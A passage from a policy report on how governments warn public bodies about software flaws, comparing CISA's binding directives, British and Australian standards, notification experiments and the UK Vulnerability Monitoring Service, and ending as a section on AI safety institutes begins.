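| 1 August | The agency isolates the database server and the first GeoServer, and asks CISA for help |
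| 6 August | Attackers are still running commands on the second GeoServer |

CISA drew three lessons, the first about slow patching. The breached agency had not patched the first server 11 days after the flaw was disclosed, or the second after more than three weeks. But the first break-in came four days before CISA listed the flaw, and the second came within the period that CISA's directive allowed for fixing it, so the agency was not yet late. CISA points out that it encourages agencies to fix such flaws at once, but busy managers tend to plan around the deadline. Britain's NCSC recommends patching internet-facing software within five days. Counted from the disclosure, that period would have ended on 5 July, before either break-in.

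From 11 July, finding the attackers mattered more than patching. A patch would have protected the second server but would not have removed them from the first. They moved from the first server to a web server and then to the database server, guessing passwords along the way.

Another of CISA's lessons is that staff did not review alerts continuously. If somebody had followed up the 15 July alert, the agency would have known about the intruders after four days instead of three weeks. As at Ireland's health service in 2021, the agency had bought a tool that worked, but nobody was reading its alerts. The web server had no detection software.

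The agency had also gone a long time without rehearsing its plan for responding to an attack, and it had no procedure for bringing in outsiders. CISA's investigators could not get remote access to the system that collected the agency's logs, and they had to wait for a board that approves technical changes before installing their own detection software. Such boards are meant to stop careless changes from breaking services, but this one had no fast route for emergencies. A short rehearsal would probably have exposed the problem.

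The agency also did not fully remove the attackers at first. It isolated the two infected servers it knew about, but the attackers kept using the second GeoServer for at least five more days. Finding one infected machine is a reason to search for others, starting with those that run the same software.

CISA's advisories, like the ICO's and PwC's reviews, cover only detected breaches, so they don't show how often bodies that follow advice are breached anyway.

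### How to word the advice

Most alerts begin by telling readers to install the update, which is still the right first instruction for most of them. But many readers assume that installing it is all they need to do, and the forms they use to report back cover only that step.

An alert should give the lowest safe version for each release line and the command that shows which version is running. The reply should include the running version number. Typing a number takes a technician no longer than ticking a box, and an official can check the number against the alert.

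If an alert concerns a component that programmers build into other products, it should also name the files to search for and any products the agency knows contain it. A reply of "not affected" is more reliable if the technician has to say how they checked.

The date attacks began is the most useful fact for an organisation deciding whether to look for intruders. If attacks began before it patched, it should look. However, agencies often don't know the date at first. The Dutch centre announced the May date in August, when many owners must have considered the matter closed. A revised advisory with a new version number is easy to overlook, so agencies should send a fresh alert about such a change to everyone who has already reported that they have finished.

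The main text of the advice should list the steps that anyone can take, such as ending sessions and changing passwords, in the order to do them, because restarting or patching a machine too early can destroy evidence. Specialist work needs different treatment, because few hospitals and almost no small councils employ somebody who can examine a firewall's memory. CISA asked federal agencies only to copy the memory and upload the file, and its own analysts looked for the intruder. It also let organisations outside the federal government use this service.

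All this makes alerts longer, and Herley's objection to advice that takes more effort than it is worth applies here too. Asking every organisation to search for intruders after every patch would be wasteful, because attackers never exploit most flaws. CISA's June directive requires the check only in certain cases and lets agencies postpone work on less dangerous flaws, which should free some of the time the searches need.

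## Do binding orders work better than advice?

CISA publishes a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. Federal civilian agencies must fix them by a deadline, while state governments and county hospitals see the same list and can ignore it. The federal agencies patch faster, which suggests that an order has more effect than advice alone. This comparison is about as close as the subject gets to an experiment. The evidence for the broader standards that Britain and Australia impose on their own departments is much weaker.

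### What CISA can order

Section 3553 of title 44 of the US Code lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, which CISA writes and follows up on. *BOD 22-01*, which created the list in November 2021, covers federal civilian departments and agencies, including the systems that contractors run for them. It excludes national security systems and some systems belonging to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

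The Department of Veterans Affairs is a civilian department, so its hospitals have to comply. Most American hospitals are private or belong to a state or county, so they do not have to. CISA (2021) only "strongly recommends" that state and local governments and businesses give the same flaws priority.

CISA adds a flaw to the list, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, if it has an official identification number, if there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and if owners can take some clear action, usually installing a patch. The requirement for evidence keeps the list short. According to CISA's published questions and answers on the directive, attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities, and the national database held more than 160,000. A department that worked through that database in order of severity score would spend much of its time on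 flaws nobody was attacking, and would be slow to reach the flaws with modest scores that attackers combine to get in.

The directive set deadlines of six months for flaws numbered before 2021 and two weeks for newer ones. Edwards (2024) found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* that from the spring of 2022 CISA allowed three weeks for most new entries. Edwards works for Bitsight, which scans the internet for weaknesses and analyses how quickly organisations fix them.

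CISA grants no waivers. An agency that can't patch a machine in time must isolate it or take it off the network. Agencies report their progress mainly through scanning tools that feed a central dashboard, so reporting depends less on staff remembering to fill in forms.

Agencies that missed a deadline under the 2021 directive faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. But CISA reports their progress each year to the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. Much of the order's force probably comes from officials knowing that this office can see which agencies are late.

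### How much faster the agencies patch

None of the figures on the directive's effect comes from an independent auditor, and CISA produced most of them. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, set out CISA's figures on the agency's blog in 2023. The Record reported more from Goldstein, who ran CISA's cybersecurity division at the time. Edwards drew on Bitsight's scans of more than a million organisations worldwide.

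| Measure | Agencies under orders | Bodies that only get advice | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more | Down 72% | Down 31% (state and local governments and infrastructure operators that CISA scans) | CISA |
| Exposure to attack through listed internet-facing flaws, 2022 to 2023 | Down 79% | No figure | CISA |
| Chance of fixing a listed flaw by CISA's deadline | 63% higher than for other organisations | About 40%, the average for all organisations | Bitsight, a vendor |

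The 45-day measure is the most useful because it compares the two groups. Suppose that at the start half of all listed flaws stayed open for 45 days in both groups (an invented figure). The agencies would have ended at 14% and the others at about 35%. Both groups could read the catalogue, so the 31% drop among the others roughly shows what published advice achieved, along with anything else that was improving at the time. The gap between the groups roughly shows the effect of the order.

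That gap may understate or overstate the effect of the order. The unbound bodies had volunteered for CISA's scans, so they were probably more careful than most, and a typical county may have improved less. But the agencies also had the dashboard, and CISA could ask them what was going wrong, which may explain part of the gap. CISA doesn't say how the two groups compared at the start, and it was judging its own policy.

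Bitsight has less reason to flatter CISA, but it sells products to people who worry about patching. It could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue, because its scans cover only systems that face the internet. Federal agencies are a tiny part of its sample, so the 40% average is close to the rate for bodies under no orders. A rate 63% higher would be about 65%. The Register, reporting on Bitsight's research, put the agencies' rate 56% above that of private companies, which would make it about 62%. On either figure, agencies under a binding order miss the deadline for more than a third of the listed flaws that Bitsight can see.

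In December 2023 CISA disclosed that attackers had got into a federal agency through a flaw the agency had left unfixed for more than three months after the deadline. The flaw was in Adobe ColdFusion, a program for building websites.

The catalogue may also speed up patching among organisations that don't have to follow it. Edwards found that organisations took 175 days to resolve half of the listed flaws Bitsight detected, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Some of that gap must come from the flaws themselves, since attackers favour serious flaws in widely used products, which owners would probably patch sooner anyway. Goldstein and colleagues reported a much smaller difference, of nine days on average and 36 days for internet-facing flaws. They used a mean where Edwards used a median, and presumably studied a different set of organisations, so the results don't contradict each other,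 but a single figure is a poor measure of patching speed.

Binding orders can shorten the time an agency stays exposed to a flaw, but even full compliance wouldn't get many flaws patched before the first attack. CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence that attackers have used it, so the time an agency has to patch it starts after the attacks have begun. CISA says that 42% of the flaws attackers use are in use on the day of disclosure, and half within two days.

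### From one deadline to sixteen combinations

The deadlines in the 2021 catalogue did not depend on where in an agency the flaw was. Goldstein and colleagues noted that a flaw in a public web server that gives access to customers' accounts is far more urgent than the same flaw in an internal system that shows the cafeteria menu.

In June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which, according to ExecutiveGov, revoked two earlier directives. The deadline for each flaw depends on whether the machine is open to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. Each of these four questions has two possible answers, which gives 16 combinations, and Tenable, which sells scanning tools, describes the result as a 16-tier table of deadlines.

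Agencies have three days to fix flaws that meet at least three of the four criteria. CISA found that only 1% of the agencies' vulnerabilities needed patching that fast, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that CISA did not set a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet. Agencies will have to meet the three-day deadline after severe cuts to their staff and budgets.

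The directive is also meant to uncover machines that agencies have forgotten. According to CISA's summary (2026), agencies must label every machine that the public can reach and confirm their internet addresses and domain names to CISA every quarter. That should help find forgotten servers, but it should help less with forgotten software on known servers.

It is too early to know whether the directive has worked. Butera said agencies had 180 days to bring in some of the new procedures, which gives them until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026) set the same date for cloud suppliers to adopt matching rules. Other contractors are not directly subject to the directive, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts, according to the legal briefing *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). States, councils and most hospitals were again encouraged, but not required,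 to follow it.

### British departments must submit to an examination

Britain's GovAssure programme requires central government departments to be checked against a standard, but it does not order them to fix a specific flaw by a set date.

The standard is the Cyber Assessment Framework. Its principles break down into narrower outcomes, such as managing vulnerabilities or controlling who has access to a system. The assessor decides whether the organisation has achieved, partly achieved or not achieved each outcome. The NCSC wrote it this way to discourage people from treating it as a checklist. Government sets two target levels, the baseline and enhanced profiles, and each critical system has to reach one of them.

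Before April 2023, departments assessed themselves and nobody had to confirm their answers. They also chose which extra standards to adopt. Even so, according to the NAO, the Cabinet Office estimated in 2022 that only a quarter of government organisations met the minimum standard. GovAssure replaced the old arrangement with outside review.

By August 2024, independent assessors had reviewed 58 critical departmental systems. The National Audit Office reported that the assessors found basic controls at low levels of maturity, and that the government was less resilient than it had previously estimated. It also concluded that the government would miss its target of making its critical functions resilient to attack by 2025.

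These results cannot show whether GovAssure makes departments safer. The programme was 16 months old, and a first assessment only records where a department started. Measuring improvement would require a second review of the same systems. The first round did give ministers a more accurate but gloomier picture than departments' own estimates had.

The 58 systems probably make government as a whole look more secure than it is. GovAssure does not cover the highest-risk legacy systems, which departments rank under a separate framework, and the National Audit Office thought those were likely to be worse.

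### What hospitals must do

NHS trusts have the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, the annual self-assessment now based on the NCSC's framework. NHS England's *Board and executive assurance*, a letter to the chairs and chief executives of trusts, calls it the standard that all frontline NHS organisations "are expected to comply with". For the returns due at the end of June 2026 it picked out the seven outcomes that it thought did most for a hospital's resilience:

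- keeping a complete inventory of equipment, software and data
- managing the risks that come from suppliers
- controlling who can get into systems
- managing vulnerabilities
- making backups and testing that they work
- monitoring for signs of attack
- planning and rehearsing the response to an incident

Unlike an American directive, the section on vulnerabilities leaves each trust to set and enforce its own time limits. Two trusts could both comply even if one allowed five days for an urgent patch and the other allowed thirty. The other requirements are sensible. A trust must have a documented process for finding flaws, ranking them, fixing them and checking the fix, which many of the breached organisations failed to do. Exceptions need formal approval, an end date and other protections in the meantime.

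NHS England promised to go further from September 2026 with "directive cyber policies" on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), high-severity alerts and software that detects attacks on individual computers. The next version of the toolkit would include these policies and move to version 4.0 of the NCSC's framework, and requirements would tighten every year until 2030. The letter gave no date for issuing all the policies and no penalty for ignoring one. Even if a policy appeared on time in September, NHS England could not use the toolkit to see who had followed it until the next annual return.

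The alerts policy matters most here, because trusts' existing deadlines are for responding to an alert. According to NHS England's *Cyber security*, its cyber programme also aims to make sure that trusts act on alerts and submit plans for fixing the problem. If the new policy set a deadline for installing the fix itself and required proof, it would come close to what CISA does with federal agencies.

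### A Bill aimed mainly at suppliers

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would strengthen the legal requirements. According to UK Parliament, it would amend the 2018 NIS Regulations, which already cover hospitals. Business Quarter reported that the Bill would return to the Lords on 7 December, so it is close to becoming law.

The bill would bring four groups under the regulations. Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* lists them as data centres, managed service providers, suppliers that regulators designate as critical, and "large load controllers", which manage large flows of electricity to or from smart appliances. Managed service providers run other organisations' IT, and a minister told the Lords that medium and large ones would be covered, according to the parliamentary record on Westminster Brief.

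None of the four groups is made up of councils or departments, but both buy from them, as do GP practices and hospitals. A small council that can't judge its IT company's work would benefit from a regulator that could. Designation could also matter to the NHS, because the Synnovis attack showed that an attack on a supplier can stop operations at hospitals whose own systems the attackers never entered. Most of the burden would still fall on companies, and the NIS rules would still exclude local government unless ministers added it.

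Ministers plan to consult before introducing the duties in stages through secondary legislation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. ComplianceHub, a compliance website, expects little practical effect before about 2028.

The UK government was still adding to its plans in the summer, and its proposals included a possible ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*).

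### Australia's eight tasks

Australia requires most federal departments and agencies to take eight technical measures, known as the Essential Eight. They must patch applications, patch operating systems, use multi-factor authentication, limit administrators' powers, keep backups, and restrict what programs, Microsoft Office macros and web content can do on a computer. Since July 2022 they have had to reach level two for all eight, on a scale from zero to three.

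The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, reported that only 15% of government entities had reached level two in every part of its security standard in 2024, down from 25% in 2023. The directorate had tightened the standard in November 2023, so an entity could do the same work in both years and drop out of the total.

The 15% figure is also low because it counts only entities that passed all eight measures, and the other 85% may have passed some of them. If 80% of entities passed each measure, and failures were independent of each other, only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% would pass all eight. In reality, weak organisations tend to be weak at several things, so the pass rate for a typical measure was probably lower than 80%.

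The Australian figures are self-reported, and the country's national auditors have found that some departments rated themselves more highly than the evidence supported. The figures show that most of a government's departments can fall short of a standard even when it is compulsory. They don't show how many would have met it without the rule, because there is no group of similar bodies exempt from the requirement to compare them with.

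### The case against compulsion

Binding orders can lead people to meet the formal requirements without fixing the problem. The American agencies that misreported their Cisco fixes were under a binding order, but CISA caught the mistake because the order also required an inventory. A requirement for a version number or scan result is harder to meet without fixing the problem than a requirement for a policy document, and much of what the NHS toolkit requires is policies and processes.

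Outside assessors make flattering answers less likely, but they are slow. GovAssure's assessors reviewed 58 systems in 16 months, while federal agencies fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws in roughly the first two years of the American catalogue. The work is very different, because a scanner can detect a missing patch on a server, but somebody has to interview staff and read documents to judge whether a department could recover from an attack. Governments probably need both cheap automatic checks for every body and expensive reviews for the systems that matter most.

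Funding is the harder problem. Neither GovAssure nor the NHS letter came with money for the repairs they might show to be necessary. The NAO notes that half of the central and local bodies and emergency services surveyed by government said that budgets for replacing legacy systems frequently went to something else. An order can help a security manager secure a share of the existing budget, which is useful when the job is a night's patching but much less so when the machine needs replacing or there is nobody to do the work. The American results offer little evidence about such cases, because the catalogue contains only flaws that already have a clear remedy.

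Compulsory work can also push out more valuable work that nobody has ordered. CISA largely accepted this when it let agencies postpone fixing more than 60% of their vulnerabilities. Postponing the low-ranking flaws is risky because, as CISA noted in 2021, some of the most damaging attacks have combined several flaws, some of them with low scores. The risk seems reasonable when the alternative is to fix everything late, but attackers will sometimes find a useful combination among the postponed flaws.

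The American rule would be harder to apply to hospitals. An office can tolerate having to patch a server or disconnect it, but a hospital might have to stop scanning patients if its MRI machine runs software that only the manufacturer can update. CISA is willing to count isolation as removal, so the hospital could comply by separating the machine from the rest of its network, provided that it can still get the images to doctors. NHS England instead lets a trust formally accept the risk, which keeps the scanner running but also gives a trust that hasn't got round to the work an easy way to close the alert. A stricter rule could allow the exception only where the trust has isolated the machine and set a date for replacing it.

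There is little agreement on what should happen to an organisation that disobeys an order. Fining a hospital takes money from patient care. Peers debating the Bill considered making executives personally liable, as SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reported. That would spare the hospital's budget, but a chief executive who could lose their career over an unpatched server may hesitate to tell anyone about it. CISA's directive seems to have sped up patching without either punishment, so a milder first step would be to publish a list of organisations that are late to patch, or to have their funders call them.

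## Does telling a body about its own flaw work better than a general warning?

CISA's catalogue lists flaws that attackers are using, but each agency still has to find out which of its machines have them. A direct notification saves the recipient that work, because the sender has already found the flaw on the recipient's system. Researchers have tested such messages for more than ten years. They scan the internet for a flaw, write to a random selection of the owners, and leave the rest alone for a while as a control group. Then they compare how many in each group fix the problem.

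Owners who got a message nearly always did better than those who did not, by between about two and 47 percentage points. The owners were mostly website owners, hosting firms and network operators, and no experiment reported separate results for hospitals or councils. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what makes a notification work than of how much it would help the NHS.

### Heartbleed, when everybody had heard the warning

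Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and private keys. Its disclosure on 7 April 2014 made news around the world, so the case is a good test of what a personal message adds to a general warning.

Three weeks later researchers scanned the internet and found 588,686 machines that were still vulnerable. They left out more than half of these because the owners probably had no way to patch them. For the rest, they looked up the address that each network publishes for abuse complaints, which gave them 4,648 contacts for 212,805 machines. They emailed each contact a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a repair guide, sending the email to a random half of the contacts on 28 April and to the other half on 7 May.

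After one day, 20.6% of the contacts in the notified half had begun patching, against 10.8% of the others. After eight days the shares were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the emails had led about 13 more contacts in every hundred to begin patching. The other half then received its emails and caught up, and both halves levelled off at about 57%.

*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025), a review of 15 large campaigns, lists the Heartbleed result as 57% mitigated. That figure overstates the campaign's success. The Heartbleed researchers counted a contact once it had patched one machine on its list. Every group had also received an email by then, so it is unclear how much of the 57% would have happened anyway.

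All 17 operators who answered a survey said they had known about Heartbleed and had already done some work on it. They most often said that machines were still vulnerable because they didn't control them directly or because their own scans had missed them. The sample is small and the respondents were friendly, but their answers fit the case of the American agency whose scanner didn't check the folder where Telerik was installed. For owners like these, the useful part of a notification is the list of machines.

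More than three-quarters of the contacts never replied to the email, but 59% of these had patched something within three weeks. A sender who wants to know whether a warning worked has to scan again rather than count replies.

### When the message is news

A direct message adds more when nobody else would have told the owner. *Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) reported on emails about two kinds of problem. Some websites ran old versions of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, with flaws that a published update fixed, and others had left the folder holding their source code and its history open to the public. A similar 2016 experiment by some of the same researchers compared old WordPress versions with script errors that the owners had probably never heard of.

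| Problem | When the messages went out | Fixed by notified owners | Fixed in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old WordPress versions | 2016 | 25–27% | 23% |
| Script errors unknown to the owner | 2016 | 9–17% | 2% |
| Old WordPress versions | 2017 | 16–18% | 14% |
| Exposed source-code folders | 2017 | 20–26% | 13% |

The ranges cover the different channels and kinds of message. Of the 8,773 WordPress sites that the researchers did not warn in 2016, 1,134 moved to a newer, safe version during the experiment anyway, and another 360 dropped WordPress or went offline. Later versions of WordPress also install security updates automatically, so Stock and colleagues suspect that many of the sites still vulnerable in 2017 had no active maintainer, in which case a warning email would reach nobody responsible for the site.

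There was no general warning about the script errors and no ready-made update. Only four of the 185 sites in the control group fixed them, while notified sites fixed them almost six times as often.

This suggests that agencies should notify public bodies directly mainly about mistakes that a general alert can't describe, such as a wrong setting, an exposed folder or a forgotten website. A hospital that has patched most of its machines in response to an alert also gains from hearing which ones it missed. If its technicians are already working through a correct list of machines to patch, direct notification adds little.

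### Letters, lawyers and friendly emails

The largest effect came from an experiment about a privacy setting. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, looked for German websites that used Google Analytics, a tool for studying visitors, without the setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses. German data protection authorities and a court regarded this as a breach of privacy law. The researchers identified 4,594 owners of these sites and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of 18 versions of a message, which combined two channels, three senders and three ways of describing the problem.

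By the end, after two months and one reminder, 56.6% of notified owners had fixed the problem, against 9.2% of the control group. The version mattered a great deal. These are the shares that had fixed it after the first message, before any reminder:

| What varied | Share of owners who fixed the problem |
|---|---|
| Channel | Letter 44%, email 34% |
| Sender | University law group 45%, private citizen 40%, computer scientists 39% |
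| Description | Legal breach with possible fines 50%, legal breach 43%, privacy problem 30% |

At the end of the study, the most successful combination, a letter from the lawyers about legal compliance, had a success rate of 76.3%, compared with 33.9% for an email from the computer scientists about privacy.

A national agency can't assume that a threatening letter would work as well with a hospital. Maass and colleagues left out public-sector sites, including those of municipalities and universities, because the fines did not apply to them. They also chose a problem that owners could fix quickly and had no reason to leave alone, whereas a software update might break something. They looked up every postal and email address by hand, with three researchers visiting each site.

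Some of the study's methods would suit a public agency better than the threat of fines. Owners were offered a free web tool that showed whether the problem was still there, and nearly half of those notified appear to have used it. Seven months later, only 3.5% of the sites that had complied had slipped back. More than a third of the owners who complied did so by removing Google Analytics altogether, and about a fifth of survey respondents had not known that their site used it. A council warned about an old website may likewise find it quickest to close the site.

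Changing only the style of an email achieved much less. Stock and colleagues tried six versions, including one with a digital signature to prove who had sent it and a friendly one that left out the technical details. None was significantly better than all the others. The signature did not help with the exposed folders, and the friendly version did worst.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, compared warnings sent to different recipients with different levels of detail. They warned network operators about industrial control systems exposed to the internet, missing firewall rules, and machines that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. Their scans had found about 310,000 machines of this last kind. A full explanation sent straight to the network's listed contact worked best, with a statistically significant improvement over the control group. Most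 contacts still did nothing, and many of those who acted fixed only some of their machines. According to Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, the share fixed was 18% at most.

Reminders help up to a point. Li and colleagues found that repeat messages led to no further patching. Stock and colleagues found that notified owners' lead over others in fixing exposed folders grew from seven percentage points to eleven after a first reminder, but a second had no further effect. If an agency gets no reply to two emails, it should probably phone a different contact.

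### Reaching someone who can fix it

Most warnings fail before anyone considers the flaw, but the few owners who read the details usually fix it. In one version of their email, Stock and colleagues included an image that loaded from their own server, so they could tell when somebody opened it. The owners of at least 32% of the sites with exposed folders opened the email, and about a quarter of those owners went on to view the detailed report. At least 72% of the owners who viewed it then fixed the problem.

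Some warnings went unread for technical reasons. In the first round, 85% of the emails to addresses beginning "security@" bounced, although that is the address an outsider would try. About a tenth of the emails sent to Google's mail servers were opened, compared with more than a third at most other providers, probably because Google's spam filter caught the rest. The researchers also found that recipients did not trust them. An unexpected email from a stranger about a security problem, with a link to click, looks like the phishing emails that hospital staff learn to ignore. The NCSC or NHS England would have an advantage because recipients know who they are and can check that a message is genuine.

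The listed contact may also be the wrong organisation. Many websites run on a hosting company's machines, and the public records often point to that company. Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Curtain*, interviewed staff at 24 hosting firms and web agencies in eleven countries. Most firms routinely handled warnings, looked after their own infrastructure and took down phishing pages and malware, but they regarded flaws in a customer's website as the customer's business. Customers pay little for shared hosting, so a firm has little reason to spend time chasing one of them about a flaw.

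This division of responsibility may help to explain the results of a newer trial, reported in *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024). After the researchers warned the parties affected by malicious PDF files, 29.6% of the files in the notified group disappeared, against 6.1% in the control group. Hosting firms accept that removing files planted by criminals is their job.

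A small council that rents space for its website could therefore be unaware of a flaw that its host knows about. Hosts can also overreact. During the 2016 experiment, some threatened to take customers' sites down unless the owners fixed them quickly. A council can reduce both risks with a contract that requires the host to pass on every warning and specifies who should receive it.

### One phone book, one network, 98%

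National response teams can pass warnings on to owners whom an outsider can't identify. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes a campaign that relied on them to fix a dangerous setting in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a website's name into the number of the computer that runs it. With this setting, an outsider could add or change DNS entries and send visitors somewhere else. In 2017 the researchers found it on servers responsible for nearly 382,000 domain names, including at least 359 belonging to government bodies and 302 to health institutions.

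Over about a year, researchers emailed 200 response teams and other contacts, and by the end owners had fixed 98% of the domains. The paper treats this as a success for national teams, but most of the fixed domains relied on a single Japanese network, which ran the servers behind 95.4% of the vulnerable domains. After the researchers contacted Japan's national team in May 2017, the number of vulnerable domains worldwide fell to about 43,000, although operators in Japan had fixed only 29 servers.

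In the next round, which had a comparison group, the effect almost disappeared. The researchers emailed 44 teams from a European association of response teams and compared them with 36 teams outside it. Owners in the notified teams' territories fixed 20.4% of their servers, against 19.2% elsewhere. For domain names, the notified group did worse, at 14.2% against 22.3%. Owners in the notified teams' territories did act faster at first. The two groups may have differed from the start, since only the notified teams belonged to the association.

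The 98% shows how much protection one repair at a large supplier can bring, which matters to hospitals and councils that share suppliers, but it is poor evidence of what an average warning achieves. About 2% of the national teams replied that acting on the flaw was outside their mandate. The Dutch centre had believed the same about most warnings in 2019.

### Britain scans its own public bodies

The UK's Vulnerability Monitoring Service routinely does what these researchers did for a few weeks at a time. It scans about 6,000 public bodies from outside for around 1,000 kinds of vulnerability. When it detects one, it sends the organisation an alert with instructions for fixing that particular problem, and staff track the case until it is closed.

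The Government Digital Service's earlier *Vulnerability monitoring service* describes two levels of monitoring. Basic monitoring automatically covers every address ending in gov.uk, nhs.uk, police.uk and several other public-sector endings, but checks only domain settings. Extended monitoring looks for flaws in websites, exposed files and other weaknesses, but an organisation has to ask for it. If that arrangement still holds for councils and hospitals, the service does not check all 6,000 bodies for all 1,000 kinds of flaw, and the councils with the fewest staff are probably the least likely to have asked for extended monitoring.

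How the organisation hears about a flaw also depends on how serious it is. If a government organisation has a critical flaw, staff at the Government Digital Service email or telephone the organisation. If another public body has one, they contact the central team responsible for that body's cyber security. The organisation usually has to look up less serious findings itself. It can connect its own security monitoring software to the service's data, or see domain problems on an NCSC website after proving that it owns the domain. Occasionally a campaign team contacts the organisation about them. A council without monitoring software may never see a minor finding.

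*Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, a UK government press release from February 2026, reports that about 400 confirmed vulnerabilities are resolved each month. That is about 4,800 a year across 6,000 bodies, or less than one each, so the workload is modest. Even a technician who subscribes to a dozen mailing lists can take such a rare message seriously. The small number could mean that public bodies have few flaws visible from outside, or that the scans miss many of them.

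### What the 84% measures

The government published three results. The median time to fix domain-related flaws fell from 50 days to 8, the median for other flaws fell from 53 days to 32, and the backlog of critical domain-related flaws shrank by 75%. Half of all cases take longer than the median. The two cuts in fix times are:

- domain-related flaws: (50 − 8) ÷ 50 = 84%
- other flaws: (53 − 32) ÷ 53 ≈ 40%

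Ministers' headline gave 84% as the cut in "cyber-attack fix times", and they announced that critical weaknesses across the public sector would now be fixed six times faster. Only the domain flaws improved that much (50 ÷ 8 ≈ 6.3). Bodies now fix the other flaws about 1.7 times faster, with a median of 32 days. That median would be about eight and a half days if those flaws had improved as much as the domain flaws.

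Both kinds of flaw initially took about the same time to fix, so the later difference probably comes from the repair itself. Somebody with access to the domain settings can often correct an entry in minutes, without restarting anything or asking a ward for permission. If that used to take 50 days, most of the delay must have come from waiting for somebody to notice the message, understand it or accept responsibility for it. A precise instruction and a reminder can remove much of that delay. The other flaws still take 32 days to fix, against the NCSC's recommended five, because staff may also have to test a patch, find a time to restart systems or persuade a supplier to release an update.

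The press release gives two incompatible accounts of what its figures measure. According to the main text, a weakness could once "go unnoticed for nearly 2 months", and the service has cut that time to eight days. According to the notes at the end, the figures measure how long organisations took to fix a weakness after being alerted. If a wrong setting appears on 1 March, a scan detects it on 20 March and somebody corrects it on 28 March, the fix time is 8 days but the exposure is 27. Continuous scanning should keep the time before detection short, but the government has not published how long detection takes.

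The notes also change what the 50 days mean. If the days are counted from the alert, the organisations in the earlier figure had received an alert too, so the comparison is between an older way of alerting people and the present one. It may be good evidence that clear instructions and persistent follow-up work better than a bare notice, but it can't show how either compares with a general warning, because no group received only a general warning.

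There was also no control group. In the experiments, control groups fixed between 2% and 23% of their flaws within weeks without any message, and departments were under other pressure to improve while the service was growing. The mix of flaws may have changed as well. If the scans began to pick up more flaws that were easy to fix, the median would fall even if nobody worked faster.

A median fix time can also hide flaws that were never fixed. Suppose ten organisations receive an alert, six fix the flaw in 8 days and four never do. If officials calculate the median only from finished cases, it is 8 days. The smaller backlog suggests this is not a large problem for critical domain flaws, although the government gave a percentage without saying how many remained. It published no backlog figure for the other flaws, which are more likely to remain unfixed.

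According to The Record's *After years of government cyber trouble, UK turns to automated scanning*, officials did not disclose how often attackers had exploited the flaws, or whether the total number of flaws or break-ins had changed. Without those figures, nobody can tell how many attacks the faster repairs prevented.

The scans also cover only systems that can be reached from the internet. Before WannaCry, such a scan might have found the hospitals that had left file sharing open to the internet, but not the unpatched computers behind their firewalls.

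Officials could test which kind of message gets flaws fixed without leaving any hospital unaware of a flaw. They could alert every organisation at once, and also give a random half a phone call or send their chief executives a named instruction. When the service adds a new kind of flaw and staff can't contact everybody on the same day, they could choose the order at random, as the Heartbleed researchers did.

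### Permission is compulsory, a reader is not

The UK government's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* requires central departments and the agencies they sponsor to authorise the service to monitor all their internet-facing systems, and to give its staff the information they need to do so. The authorisation clause uses "shall", which marks a requirement rather than a recommendation in government standards.

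The policy recommends, but does not require, that organisations name a contact to "receive, review, and action" the scan findings and feed them into their existing process for managing flaws. Unlike CISA's directives, it sets no deadline for fixing flaws. An organisation can opt out of the scanning if it formally manages the risk and tells the Government Digital Service.

A department could therefore comply in full while its alerts went to a mailbox that nobody reads. The experiments lost most of their recipients at this point, and meeting the requirement would take little effort, since it means supplying a name, a telephone number and a deputy. It could stay optional because a small agency may have no suitable person, and staff at the service follow up unresolved cases anyway. But an agency with no suitable person has the greatest need of a destination for its alerts. With so many security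 posts vacant or filled temporarily, the name would also need checking every few months.

The policy is unclear about hospitals and councils. It makes lead departments responsible for ensuring that other public bodies in their remit comply, but only recommends that departments extend the requirement to those bodies. The Department of Health and Social Care could add the scanning to what it already asks of trusts, but the local government ministry would have to persuade each council separately.

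## What do AI safety institutes publish, and how does it reach public bodies?

AI safety institutes study what new AI models can do and how easily people can misuse them. Public bodies now use AI models to draft letters, summarise documents and answer questions from the public, but the institutes rarely ask a hospital or council to act on their results. By contrast, when the Vulnerability Monitoring Service detects a flaw, its staff can tell a hospital which machine to fix.

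### What the British institute produces

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). AISI says on its website that it tests leading models, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and researches how to make AI safer.

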